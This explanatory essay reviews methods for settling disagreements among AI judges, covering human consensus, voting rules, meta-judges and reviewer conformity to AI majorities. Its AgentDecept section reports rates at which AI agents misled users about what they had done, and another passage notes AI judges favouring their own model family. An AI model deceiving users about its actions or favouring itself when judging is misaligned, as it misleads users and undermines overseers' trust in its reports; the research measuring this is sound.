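A reviewer who breaks the tie on the workout advice is deciding whether specific advice is better than insightful advice. A developer could make that decision once for all such cases. Cao and colleagues used labels from the dataset in question to adjust how much each attribute counted, leaving each AI judge's attribute judgments unchanged. On new cases, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Someone still has to choose whose labels to use, and people with other priorities would label the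 cases differently.

### Sorting cases by human consensus

A team can tell whether people agree on a disputed case only if several people rate it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses three software datasets with such ratings and sorts the cases into high, partial and low human consensus. One dataset contains 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers write about changes to code. Six people scored each message from 0 to 4 on how well it explained the reason for the change. Consensus was high if all six gave the same score, partial if their scores differed by at most one point, and low if they differed by more. Half of the messages had low consensus, and only 21% had high consensus.

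AI judges can look as good as people, or better, when people disagree. On the low-consensus messages, GPT-4's scores had an alpha of 0.63 with the median human score, while the people's alpha with one another was only 0.40. But a median smooths out individual differences, so it is easier to match than another person's score. When He and colleagues made the comparison fairer by testing each person against the median of the other five, the human alpha rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's lead became small enough that it could have been due to chance. GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 when they compared it with individual people instead of a median.

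The sorting can also make an ordinary score look unusually accurate. Suppose most people would give a code summary 3 points, but two raters happen to give it 2 and 4. Those two scores put the summary in the low-consensus group. A judge that gives the usual 3 then matches the median exactly and seems more accurate than either rater, but so would any third person who gave it a 3.

He and colleagues checked for this effect by putting a person in the AI judge's place. GPT-4-turbo had appeared to lead people by 0.43 when rating how well low-consensus summaries covered the code. The human stand-in showed a similar lead, 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 in the same test. Its apparent lead is therefore not evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than people do.

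Across all cases, the best AI judge from each original study scored below the fairer human baseline on all nine comparisons, though some gaps were small or not statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better. Two systems that combine several agents did better than people on code readability, with alphas of 0.52 and 0.46 against 0.40, but these differences could be due to chance.

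He et al. recommend keeping human review for contested cases, but their data suggest that one reviewer often won't represent what people think. When six people's scores for a commit message differ by two or more points, the verdict depends heavily on which of them reviews it. The consensus groups describe disagreement among people, so a case that divides AI agents could belong to any of them. A team could find out which groups its unresolved cases fall into by having several people rate a sample.

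### Estimating which doubt more labels can remove

Having several people rate every case would defeat much of the purpose of an AI panel. Lail's method is instead meant to estimate, from the few labels available, how much of the uncertainty about a case comes from limits in the judge's knowledge and how much comes from real disagreement among people.

The judge first predicts how a group of people would divide, such as 50% "correct" and 50% "incorrect". The method treats this prediction as if it were worth a certain number of human labels, λ, and adds any real labels to it. If q is the predicted share for a label and c is the number of people who have chosen it, out of n labels so far, the estimated share is

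m = (λq + c) / (λ + n)

The method then divides the total uncertainty into two parts:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p)

Here p is the true division of opinion, which nobody observes directly, and y is the next person's label. H is entropy, which for two labels runs from 0 bits when everyone agrees to 1 bit when opinion is evenly split. The first part, E[H(p)], is the expected disagreement among people. The second part, I(y; p), is how much the next label would reveal about p, so it measures the uncertainty that more labels can reduce.

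Suppose the judge predicts an even split and its prediction counts as much as five human labels. Before anyone labels the case, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, made up of 0.87 bits of expected disagreement and 0.13 bits of ignorance. If 20 people then label the case and split 10–10, the total is still 1 bit, but expected disagreement is now 0.97 bits and ignorance is only 0.03 bits.

Lail tested the method on 500 weighted dice with known probabilities. Each die stood for a group of people, and each roll for one person's label. The ignorance estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true spread of outcomes. The disagreement estimate had a correlation of 0.45 with the true spread and −0.12 with the error. As more rolls came in, the ignorance estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the disagreement estimate barely changed. The method therefore separated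 ignorance from disagreement fairly well, but Lail supplied a measure of how informative each die's description was, which isn't available for real cases.

The test on the sentence pairs was less successful because the method treated nearly every prediction as worth about five labels. It could not usefully distinguish the pairs that the judge predicted reliably, so it ranked pairs mostly by how many labels they already had, much like the simpler rule that performed as well. According to Lail, no public dataset has both the variety of cases and the number of labels per case needed for a better test.

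Even a perfect version of this method wouldn't distinguish all four causes of deadlock, because it treats disagreement as irreducible whenever more labels won't remove it. If examiners kept disagreeing about the missing citation, the method would classify the essay as irreducibly disputed, even though the exam board could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the regulation.

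## Who should decide

The cheapest way to settle an unresolved case is to count the verdicts the AI judges have already given. A team can also send the case to another AI judge or to one or more people, let people and models vote together, or record the case as undecided. These options rest on different assumptions about why the judges disagreed.

### Counting the agents' votes

Much of the appeal of majority voting comes from the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If voters are equally accurate, are right more than half the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority is more reliable than any one of them, and a larger group is more reliable still. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time.

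AI judges don't make mistakes independently, and some are much better than others. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel drawn from seven model families did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

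Majority votes are less reliable on disputed cases. In *RubricEval* (2026), which tests how well AI judges check answers against specific requirements, a majority vote was right on 69.5% of disputed items and the best single judge on 79.9%. But to find out which judge is best, a team needs cases with known answers.

A unanimity rule that falls back on the majority also produces the same verdicts as a majority vote after the same debate. The team gains only a list of the cases on which the agents disagreed.

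An even split needs a further rule. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways for debating agents to decide. In four, the agents vote by picking one answer, ranking the answers, dividing points among them or approving as many as they like. The other three require a majority, a larger majority or all of the agents to agree on an answer they develop together. After a tied vote, the agents discuss the case for another round and vote again, but approval voting still reached no decision in 59% of cases. Voting did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks, and consensus did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks. The agents were older Llama 3 models answering questions, so the pattern may not hold for current models grading other models' work.

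Some tie-breaking rules have nothing to do with the case. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) proposes a majority vote of models in which alphabetical order settles ties. With the museum's labels, "correct" comes before "incorrect", so every tied reply would pass. A coin toss would also ignore the content of the reply, but its errors wouldn't all favour the chatbot.

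Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, use an AI judge's scores to break ties between AI jurors. AI advocates argue for each of two answers while the judge scores their arguments. The jurors, who have personas such as a retired ethics professor or a social worker, then read the transcript and vote. If they tie, the answer with the higher total score wins.

This rule at least uses information about the case, but little of it is new because the jurors have already read the judge's scores in the transcript. Every role also runs on the same model, so the judge probably shares the jurors' blind spots. With five jurors, a tie is possible only if at least one scores both answers equally, so the rule should rarely matter.

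D3's accuracy comes mostly from the jury. On one benchmark, a single juror agreed with people 72.5% of the time, five jurors 81.3% and five jurors with personas 85.1%. Harrasse and colleagues report that personas added 5.7 points on subjective tasks and only 0.5 on objective ones. But those figures are hard to reconcile with the overall result, because they put accuracy below 81% on both kinds of task.

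### Asking another AI judge

A meta-judge is an AI judge that reviews other judges' verdicts. It usually receives the original question, the answers, and the earlier verdicts. According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), it may also receive the judges' reasons and the scoring guide.

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, used an AI tie-breaker in a study of 249 failed attempts by AI agents to write engineering simulations. The agents had tested their code before submitting it, and the researchers wanted to know why the tests had missed the errors. Three models from different companies labelled each attempt with every category of failure that applied. The case went to GPT-6 Astra if their sets of labels differed at all, as they did in 145 cases (58%).

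GPT-6 Astra received the same material as the panel, plus the three judges' anonymized labels and reasons. Its instructions were to reassess the evidence without counting votes or deferring to any judge, and it could add a label that none of them had proposed. The material included correct code and test results, so the model had solid evidence of what had gone wrong. But its verdict was final, so the study's failure percentages depend heavily on one model's judgment. Hamdi and colleagues acknowledge that some classifications may be wrong.

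An AI adjudicator is most useful if it is more capable than the panel and makes different mistakes. It is easy to find a more capable model, but it may be hard to find one that makes different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 cases that a cheap judge had gotten confidently wrong, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%) repeated the error. Errors should overlap less on cases that have already divided a panel, but a new model can still repeat one side's mistake.

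The adjudicator's relationship to the model under evaluation also matters. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that each model family's judge supported that family more than the other judges did. Hiding names probably won't prevent this, because text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, and accounting for that predictability reduced the measured preference by 61%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One likely reason, described in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), is that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one.

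AI judges also differ in strictness. The three judges in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) passed 41.7%, 53.6% and 63.5% of the same items. The two more lenient judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, disagreed on 11.1% of items, so the strictest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided those items. A team could raise or lower its pass rate by changing which judge breaks ties.

Reviewing other judges' verdicts doesn't seem to add much bias in itself. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked AI judges to compare two answers, then asked again after making a change that shouldn't affect the verdict. They swapped the order of the answers, padded one, claimed that most people preferred one, or told the judge to reason before deciding. They measured the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

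Debate made the judges less consistent. When DeepSeek-V3 judged alone, 82.1% of its verdicts on one benchmark stayed the same when the order changed. After one round of debate with a copy of itself, only 71.5% did, and further rounds didn't reverse the drop. The copy's instructions encouraged it to disagree, which may explain part of the drop. Meta-judges that read separate verdicts were usually within two percentage points of a single judge. GPT-4o-mini's consistency when the order changed rose from 79.3% to 85.4% when it read verdicts from four models, though two verdicts were generally too few to help.

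But the meta-judges weren't good at recognising a better judge. Ma and colleagues added a judge that they had modified to remove order bias, and meta-judges choosing among the verdicts showed no preference for it. A consistent judge can also be inaccurate, since it can make the same mistake every time. These meta-judges read verdicts that the judges had reached separately, whereas an adjudicator that receives a debate record starts from verdicts that the debate may already have biased.

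A stronger model can also fail to settle what a standard requires. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a panel of three cheap AI judges graded 1,000 answers to maths olympiad problems, and an answer passed only if all three passed it. The panel's verdict differed from the human grader's on 121 answers. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, regraded 40 of these without seeing the earlier grades. Its verdict matched the human's on 22 and the panel's on 18. Its decisions typically depended on a technical point, such as whether a contestant can cite a classical theorem without proving it.

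Some of the 121 disputes needed no adjudicator. The panel passed 45 proofs that the human failed, and the human had given 32 of them a 4 or 5 out of 7. The AI judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round a nearly correct proof up to a pass or down to a clear fail. A scale with middle scores might have prevented many of these disputes.

### What a person can add

An olympiad's organisers have the authority to decide whether contestants can cite a theorem without proof. A model can predict their decision, perhaps very accurately, but it can't make the rule. This is the strongest argument for a human adjudicator when the standard is unclear, but it applies only to people with authority over the rules, which crowd workers don't have.

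People may also make different mistakes from the agents. The models in the Colombian law study tended to choose the same wrong option. A person with legal training might be less likely to choose it, because she learned the law in a different way. She could still make some of the same errors, especially if she reads the agents' arguments before forming her own view.

A human reviewer can also be held accountable. A candidate who fails an exam, for example, can ask the examiner for an explanation and appeal to the examiner's superior, and the exam board can retrain an examiner who keeps making mistakes. For this to work, the reviewer needs enough time to examine the case and the power to overrule the panel. Otherwise, she takes the blame for a decision that the agents effectively made.

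The obvious objection to having people break ties is cost. Ban and colleagues paid about 200 times as much for a human label as for a debate. People are also inconsistent. Thai bar examiners gave one essay scores of 1, 7 and 8.

A newer objection is that the agents may know more than the reviewer. Hamdi and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct simulation code in 87.1% of trials without running it. A reviewer with no training in the field couldn't reliably find the errors in the rest, and if two agents disagreed about them, she might side with the one that sounded more convincing. Hamdi and colleagues checked whether the code worked by comparing its output with that of correct programs, and used AI judges only to classify what had gone wrong in the agents' tests. If a program can check the disputed point, running it is better than asking a person or a model.

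### One person or several

In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions about Indian financial regulation, the author settled 174 disputes between two AI judges, Gemini and the small model phi4-mini. On numerical questions, the author sided with Gemini 44 times and with phi4-mini 24 times. On questions of regulatory interpretation, the split was 30–29.

That near-even split could mean that the two judges were equally good at interpreting regulations, or that many of the questions had two defensible answers and the author's choices were close to arbitrary. With only one reviewer, there is no way to tell. If a second person independently reviewed even a sample of the cases, how often the two reviewers agreed would help show which explanation is right.

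Adding reviewers helps most when the question has a right answer. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time. On a question of taste that divides the public 60–40, a single reviewer chosen at random gives the minority's verdict 40% of the time, a majority of three 35%, and a majority of five 32%. For such questions, recording how people divided is more informative than paying for a larger panel and reporting only the winner.

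A model can help decide which cases need a second human reviewer, even if it has no vote on the verdict. Li and colleagues used Claude this way in their review of JEV and GPT-6, calling in a second person only where Claude disagreed with the first. Claude and the first reviewer agreed on 83.5% of the reviewed JudgeBench cases but only 58.0% of those from RewardBench, so the number of second reviews avoided depends on the dataset. Claude may also share weaknesses with the AI judges under study, as Li and colleagues point out, so its agreement is only weak evidence that the reviewer is right.

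Teams can also have several people help test the models and as few as one settle the models' disagreements. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* proposes this for systematic reviews, in which researchers sort through large numbers of papers to find the relevant ones. Several people independently screen 10–20% of the papers and resolve their disagreements, and the team tests three models against those decisions. If the models perform well enough, the team accepts their unanimous decisions, and at least one person decides on the remaining papers.

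### When people and models vote together

A vote that combines people and models can give the models more power than it appears to. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, for example, two people and one model voted, so the model settled every label on which the people disagreed. The researchers reported agreement separately for each pair of voters on the grounds that people and models are not interchangeable, but their majority vote counted all three equally.

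Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, rechecked two datasets of news summaries that people had already labelled "consistent" with the article or "hallucinated", meaning that the summary contained unsupported information. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the summaries again. If the two models and the original label didn't all agree, two of the researchers reviewed the case, first separately and then together. If the researchers still disagreed, the original label, the two models and the two researchers each counted as one vote.

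Suppose the original label is "consistent" and the two people remain split. There are three possible cases:

| Original label | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Two people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | One vote each way | Hallucinated, 3–2 |
| Consistent | Hallucinated | Consistent | One vote each way | Consistent, 3–2 |
| Consistent | Consistent | Hallucinated | One vote each way | Consistent, 3–2 |

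The people's votes cancel out, so the other three votes decide the result, just as they would have before anyone reviewed the case. The final label is the models' label if they agree and the original label if they disagree. The same is true if the original label is "hallucinated".

Atasoy and colleagues then used the final labels to measure the accuracy of the same two models, which is circular because the models' votes helped decide those labels. In the top row, both models were wrong according to the dataset's original label. Their votes changed the label to match their answer, so both now count as right, even though one of the two reviewers still thinks they are wrong.

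The vote has a limited effect on the study's results because most cases never reached it. On the smaller dataset, the reviewers initially disagreed on five of 235 summaries and may have settled some of those by discussion. The vote can therefore account for at most 2.1 percentage points of accuracy, while the models gained 4.3 and 8.5. On the larger dataset, the reviewers disagreed on 17 of the 100 cases they reviewed. If that rate is scaled up to all the disputed cases, as the researchers did for their own estimates, the vote can account for at most 2.6 points, while the models gained 2.3 and 3.8. The vote could explain much of the improvement there, though probably only if discussion settled few of the disagreements.

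A third person could have broken these ties, so that the models' votes didn't affect their own scores. The researchers could also have excluded the ties and reported how many there were. Either change would remove this circularity, but the reviewers had also read the models' reasons before making their first decisions, which may have influenced many more labels.

### Leaving the case undecided

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday computer tasks and checked whether the agents misled the user about what they had done. One judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, assessed each attempt three times, answering "yes", "no" or "uncertain" each time. If at least two assessments agreed on "yes" or "no", that answer became the result. Otherwise the result was "uncertain".

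The protocol flags uncertain cases for human review. It also flags cases with a 2–1 split, cases with low average confidence, and those in which the judge agreed that there was deception but not on what kind. A flag means only that a person should look at the case, not that anyone has done so. The published deception rates come from the AI judge's verdicts and leave out the undecided cases:

deception rate = deceptive / (deceptive + not deceptive)

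Zhang and colleagues also report how many of the 477 attempts received a decision. The last column below uses that number to show what the rate would be if none of the undecided attempts were deceptive and if all of them were.

| Model | Decided | Deceptive | Published rate | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 472 | 0 | 0% | 0–1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 405 | 7 | 1.7% | 1.5–16.6% |
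| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 466 | 10 | 2.1% | 2.1–4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 414 | 62 | 15.0% | 13.0–26.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 459 | 114 | 24.8% | 23.9–27.7% |

The upper limits are unlikely, and some cases are undecided only because the judge failed or lacked usable records. But GPT-6 Astra has 72 undecided cases, and its published rate is less than half a point below DeepSeek's. If just four of those cases were deceptive and none of DeepSeek's undecided cases were, the order would reverse. Reviewing the undecided cases would therefore do more to settle this comparison than rechecking the decided ones.

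Some teams discard undecided cases. *RubricEval* had two meta-judges read the panel's reasons on persistent disputes and kept an item only if both reached the same verdict. This probably makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it removes many of the hardest items, so a judge may score better on the test than it would in practice.

Leaving a verdict undecided is honest when the evidence to settle it doesn't exist, but it is less useful when someone needs an answer. Benchmark designers can leave out a disputed summary, but an exam board still has to give every candidate a grade.

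### Matching the decider to the dispute

The four causes of deadlock call for different deciders:

| Cause | Suitable decider | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| An agent made a mistake | A program that can check the answer, a stronger AI judge from another company, or a person who knows the subject | The adjudicator makes the same mistake |
| Evidence is missing | Whoever can obtain it; otherwise nobody | The adjudicator guesses |
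| The rule is unclear | The person or organisation responsible for the rule | Different reviewers apply different interpretations |
| Values or tastes differ | Several people from the group that the decision affects | The choice of people determines the result |

An expert is needed when the reviewer has to know something that isn't in the record. Anyone can check a ticket price against a price list, but if the museum's agents disagree about the date of a mummy, an Egyptologist should decide. That expertise doesn't automatically give the Egyptologist authority over other questions, such as whether the chatbot's description of the mummy is disrespectful. If the agents disagree about that, the museum might also ask visitors and people from the community that the remains came from.

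It would still have to choose who sits on that panel, and a simple majority could outvote the people with the most at stake. Recording each group's views separately would at least show such a conflict. D3's personas can't replace these people, because an AI juror playing a social worker is still the same model as the other jurors.

When a case arrives, the museum won't know why the judges disagree. A staff member could read each case first, settle only the obvious mistakes, and send unclear rules to the manager who wrote them and questions of respect to the panel.

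## Whether reviewers follow the agents' majority

In the museum example, the ticket clerk's ruling matched the agents' 2–1 majority, but she may not have been following it. A reviewer who always sides with the majority gives the same verdicts as a majority vote but costs much more. In experiments on AI advice, people tend to follow a majority, though a divided panel influences them much less than a unanimous one. People also reject correct AI verdicts.

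### Three kinds of following

The clerk has a good reason to follow the majority if it is right more often than she is on cases like this one. This is justified deference. Suppose she is right on a share r of the disputed cases and the majority is right on a share m, and that their mistakes are independent. When they differ on a yes-or-no question, the chance that the majority is right is

m(1 − r) / [m(1 − r) + r(1 − m)]

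If a reviewer is right on 80% of the disputes about tickets and the majority on 60%, the majority is right only 27% of the time when they differ, so she should keep her own verdict. If she can only guess at the date of a mummy, the majority is right 60% of the time when they differ, and she does better by deferring to it. Both accuracy rates have to be measured on disputed cases, because a panel that is right on 95% of all replies may do little better than chance on those it disagrees about.

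A reviewer conforms when the number of agents on one side sways her more than it should as evidence. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which she takes the agents' agreement as a sign that they are right, from normative conformity, in which she doesn't want to stand apart from the group. Informational conformity can be hard to tell from justified deference, since agreement often is a sign of accuracy. It becomes a mistake when the agreement is weaker evidence than she thinks, for example because the agents are copies of one model and tend to make the same errors.

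A reviewer may also accept the majority's verdict without studying the case. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls this the "rubber-stamp effect" and links it to fatigue and repetition. The paper proposes planting wrong AI labels among the cases and rewarding reviewers who catch them. A reviewer who approves obvious errors probably isn't reading the cases.

A reviewer's rate of agreement with the majority isn't enough to distinguish these causes, or even to establish that she followed anyone. If a clerk is right 80% of the time and the majority is right 60% of the time, they will agree in 56% of cases (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) even if the clerk never sees the agents' verdicts. To measure influence, researchers therefore record people's answers before and after they see the AI's, or compare people who see the AI's answers with people who don't.

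### Unanimous and divided panels

The most detailed before-and-after experiment is in Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdwork platform. Each participant made 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to see their partner again. Participants gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, then gave a final answer.

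The advisers were decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of tests such as "older than 40?". Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), and GPT-4o turned each tree's reasoning into a short explanation. Participants' first answers were right about 64% of the time, so the advisers were slightly more accurate than the average participant.

With three advisers and two possible answers, a panel is either unanimous or split 2–1. In the table below, the switching columns cover cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's. The other two columns cover only the cases where that first answer was right and the majority was wrong.

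| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel | Switched to a 2–1 majority | Kept a correct answer against a unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer against a 2–1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

A tie-breaker rarely faces a unanimous panel, so the 2–1 columns are closer to her situation. A 2–1 majority influenced participants less than a unanimous panel did, but when it was wrong, they still gave up a correct first answer 25–40% of the time. Participants with a single adviser did so 27–51% of the time, which suggests that a divided panel of three has slightly less influence than one AI. However, these were different participants, and Tsuchiya and Baba didn't test that comparison.

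Panels of five showed the same pattern. Participants switched to the majority's answer 65–88% of the time when the panel was unanimous, 38–74% when it split 4–1 and only 21–30% when it split 3–2. Their accuracy rose significantly in all three tasks after 4–1 advice, but in none after 3–2 advice. They also became less confident after a 3–2 split, significantly so in the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from too many conflicting opinions. The 3–2 majorities may also have been right too rarely to help much.

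The participants weren't good at recognising which majorities to follow. In the income task, they switched to a 2–1 majority 46% of the time when it was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong. The gap was six percentage points for reoffending and two for dating. In those two tasks, participants switched to a unanimous panel's answer slightly more often when it was wrong. They had read an explanation from every adviser, but the explanations seem to have done little to help them find the mistakes.

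It is harder to say why participants followed the majority. Complete inattention is unlikely, because they had to identify the features each adviser had relied on before they could continue. Tsuchiya and Baba argue for a mixture of sensible vote-counting and conformity, and participants' comments support both. One changed an answer after "thinking in terms of majority voting", while another "felt I had to go along". But most participants reported little pressure, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Higher pressure ratings were associated with more switching in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size.

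The remaining 88 participants saw three advisers with names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. On average, they followed the majority no more often than participants who saw plain text.

This experiment is only a rough guide to how reviewers behave. The participants were crowdworkers making predictions about strangers, with no way to look anything up. A reviewer can usually check the evidence and may know the subject. The advisers also worked separately, whereas a debate record contains arguments that the agents have tested on one another. Those arguments could make the majority's mistakes easier to spot, or more persuasive.

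### Agreement that carries no information

People are partly justified in following unanimous panels more than divided ones. Advisers tend to agree on easy cases, and Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were more accurate when they were unanimous. To test whether agreement sways people even when it is unrelated to accuracy, researchers have to control which cases people see.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, did this with used-car advertisements. Their 240 participants, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, decided whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times, from the photographs alone, the specifications alone, and both. All participants saw the verdict based on both, and half also saw the other two, which either agreed or conflicted with each other.

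The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed, so agreement was no guide to whether it was right. Yet participants who could see the partial verdicts accepted more of the AI's correct advice (74.7%, against 69.8% for those who couldn't) and rejected less of its wrong advice (35.8%, against 41.9%). Seeing the partial verdicts changed participants' decisions only when those verdicts agreed.

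This is good evidence of informational conformity, although the participants had no reason to suspect that the agents' agreement was uninformative, and outside the experiment agreement usually is informative. Written explanations had a similar effect. They led people to accept correct advice more often but did not make them measurably better at rejecting wrong advice.

Most participants would have done better by following the AI more. They rejected its correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and its wrong advice in only 9.7%. Someone who always followed its advice would have been right 75% of the time, while the four experimental groups averaged between 61.8% and 66.9%. Conformity can therefore move a person toward the right answer for a bad reason, which would look like an improvement in a study that measures only accuracy.

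The three assessments came from one model, and participants saw them as parts of a single system. Three agents with different names might seem more independent and have more influence. The result for conflicting verdicts is more relevant to tie-breaking, because the combined verdict necessarily sided with one of the two partial ones. Participants therefore saw a 2–1 split, which made them neither more careful nor more willing to overrule the AI.

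### Pressure on matters of opinion

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, which Tsuchiya and Baba describe, people repeated a group's wrong answer in 37% of trials even though the right answer was obvious. Disagreeing with the group could bring unpleasant disapproval from other people, but it is less clear that anyone would mind disagreeing with software.

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that some people follow the agents' majority. They analysed data from 93 participants who discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents shared the participant's opinion on one topic and opposed it on the other. Each group heard the same arguments, so only the number of agents presenting them differed. Participants rated their opinions from 1 to 6 before and after the discussions.

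Participants moved an average of 0.51 points toward the agents' position when three agents opposed them, but 0.16 points away from its position when only one did. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that people resisted five unanimous opponents because they felt their freedom to decide was under attack. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and with about 30 people in each group, chance could also account for the difference between three agents and five.

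The agents appear to have influenced participants mainly through social pressure. Participants who faced three or five opposing agents felt more pressure to agree than those who faced one, with average ratings of about 3.8 in both larger groups and 2.9 with a single agent on a seven-point scale. One participant compared the group to a school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Participants who faced the larger groups didn't rate the agents' opinions as more informative.

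This seems to conflict with the low pressure that Tsuchiya and Baba's participants reported, but the tasks were very different. Song and colleagues chose topics without a correct answer, where another opinion isn't necessarily evidence. Their agents also took part in a live conversation, and a host agent pointed out that all the others agreed. A reviewer who reads a finished debate record isn't a member of the group, so she has less reason to feel left out.

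The study is most relevant to cases that depend on values or taste, such as whether the chatbot's description of a mummy is disrespectful. In these cases, a 2–1 majority gives little reason to think the two agents are right, but it could still make a reviewer reluctant to give her own opinion. Song and colleagues tested only unanimous groups, so their results don't show how strong this effect is when one agent agrees with her.

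### When people review an AI's labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied a task closer to a reviewer's job than predicting a stranger's income, because people labelled text with an AI's suggestions in front of them. In the study, 410 crowdworkers read excerpts from community conversations and chose every label that applied from a long list. The main dataset had 200 excerpts from discussions of COVID-19 in New York and a list of 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

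The group that saw no suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked for the same excerpts. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels as plain suggestions, as suggestions marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted options on the screen, and they chose 81–87% of those labels. The format made little difference compared with seeing any suggestions at all.

Without suggestions, people found four excerpts in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data, but with suggestions they found 19. An analyst using the second set of labels could conclude that this motive was fairly common, even though most unaided readers hadn't noticed it.

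Showing people GPT-4's suggestions also made the model look much better. Schroeder and colleagues measured its performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a model for finding the right labels without adding wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who worked unaided and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. A team that used its reviewers' rulings to measure a judging panel's accuracy would have the same problem if the reviewers had seen the agents' verdicts first.

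Simple laziness doesn't seem to have been the cause. People who saw suggestions spent 66–79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for those who didn't, although they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They failed basic comprehension questions about as often as the unaided group. But these questions were easy, and nearly everyone had agreed on the answers in an earlier trial, so they could detect someone who wasn't reading but not someone who had stopped thinking about the difficult labels.

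Some of the shift may have been an improvement, since a person considering 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion is a useful reminder. But GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unaided people, so they may have applied some labels in a way that most people didn't. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent set of correct answers to decide between these explanations, and there may not be one for labels this subjective.

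Each crowdworker in this study saw one list of suggestions, with no opposing view. A divided panel gives the reviewer at least two verdicts, so she can't defer to the AI without choosing between them. That probably weakens the effect, but a screen that displays "majority: incorrect" in large type would give her something close to a single suggestion again.

### Overruling an AI that is right

Reviewers can also trust the agents too little. Breast screening in Britain is a useful example because it already has a formal tie-breaking step. Two specialists read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, other readers settle the case in a process called arbitration. Some centres also send every case to arbitration when both specialists decide to recall the woman.

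Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second specialist with an AI system from Google. They used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. Most of the women had at least three years of follow-up, so the researchers knew who had later developed cancer. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules.

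In 93 cases, the pairs overruled the AI's recall of a woman who had cancer or was later diagnosed with it. The original screening had found only 13 of these cancers. Doctors found another 28 between screenings, usually because of symptoms, and 52 at the next round about three years later. If the pairs had upheld the AI's recalls, doctors might have found some of the other 80 cancers years earlier.

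However, the AI marks suspicious areas on the image, and in many of these cases it had marked the wrong one. The researchers knew the cancer's true location for 84 of the 93 women:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer, with no other areas | 24 |
| The cancer, along with other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

For the 36 women in the last row, the AI was right to recommend recall but marked the wrong area. A reader who saw healthy tissue there and rejected the recall was judging the evidence correctly. In the second row, false marks may have distracted the readers or made the AI seem unreliable. The 24 cases in the first row are the clearest failures to accept good advice, though even in these the cancer may have been too faint for a person to see.

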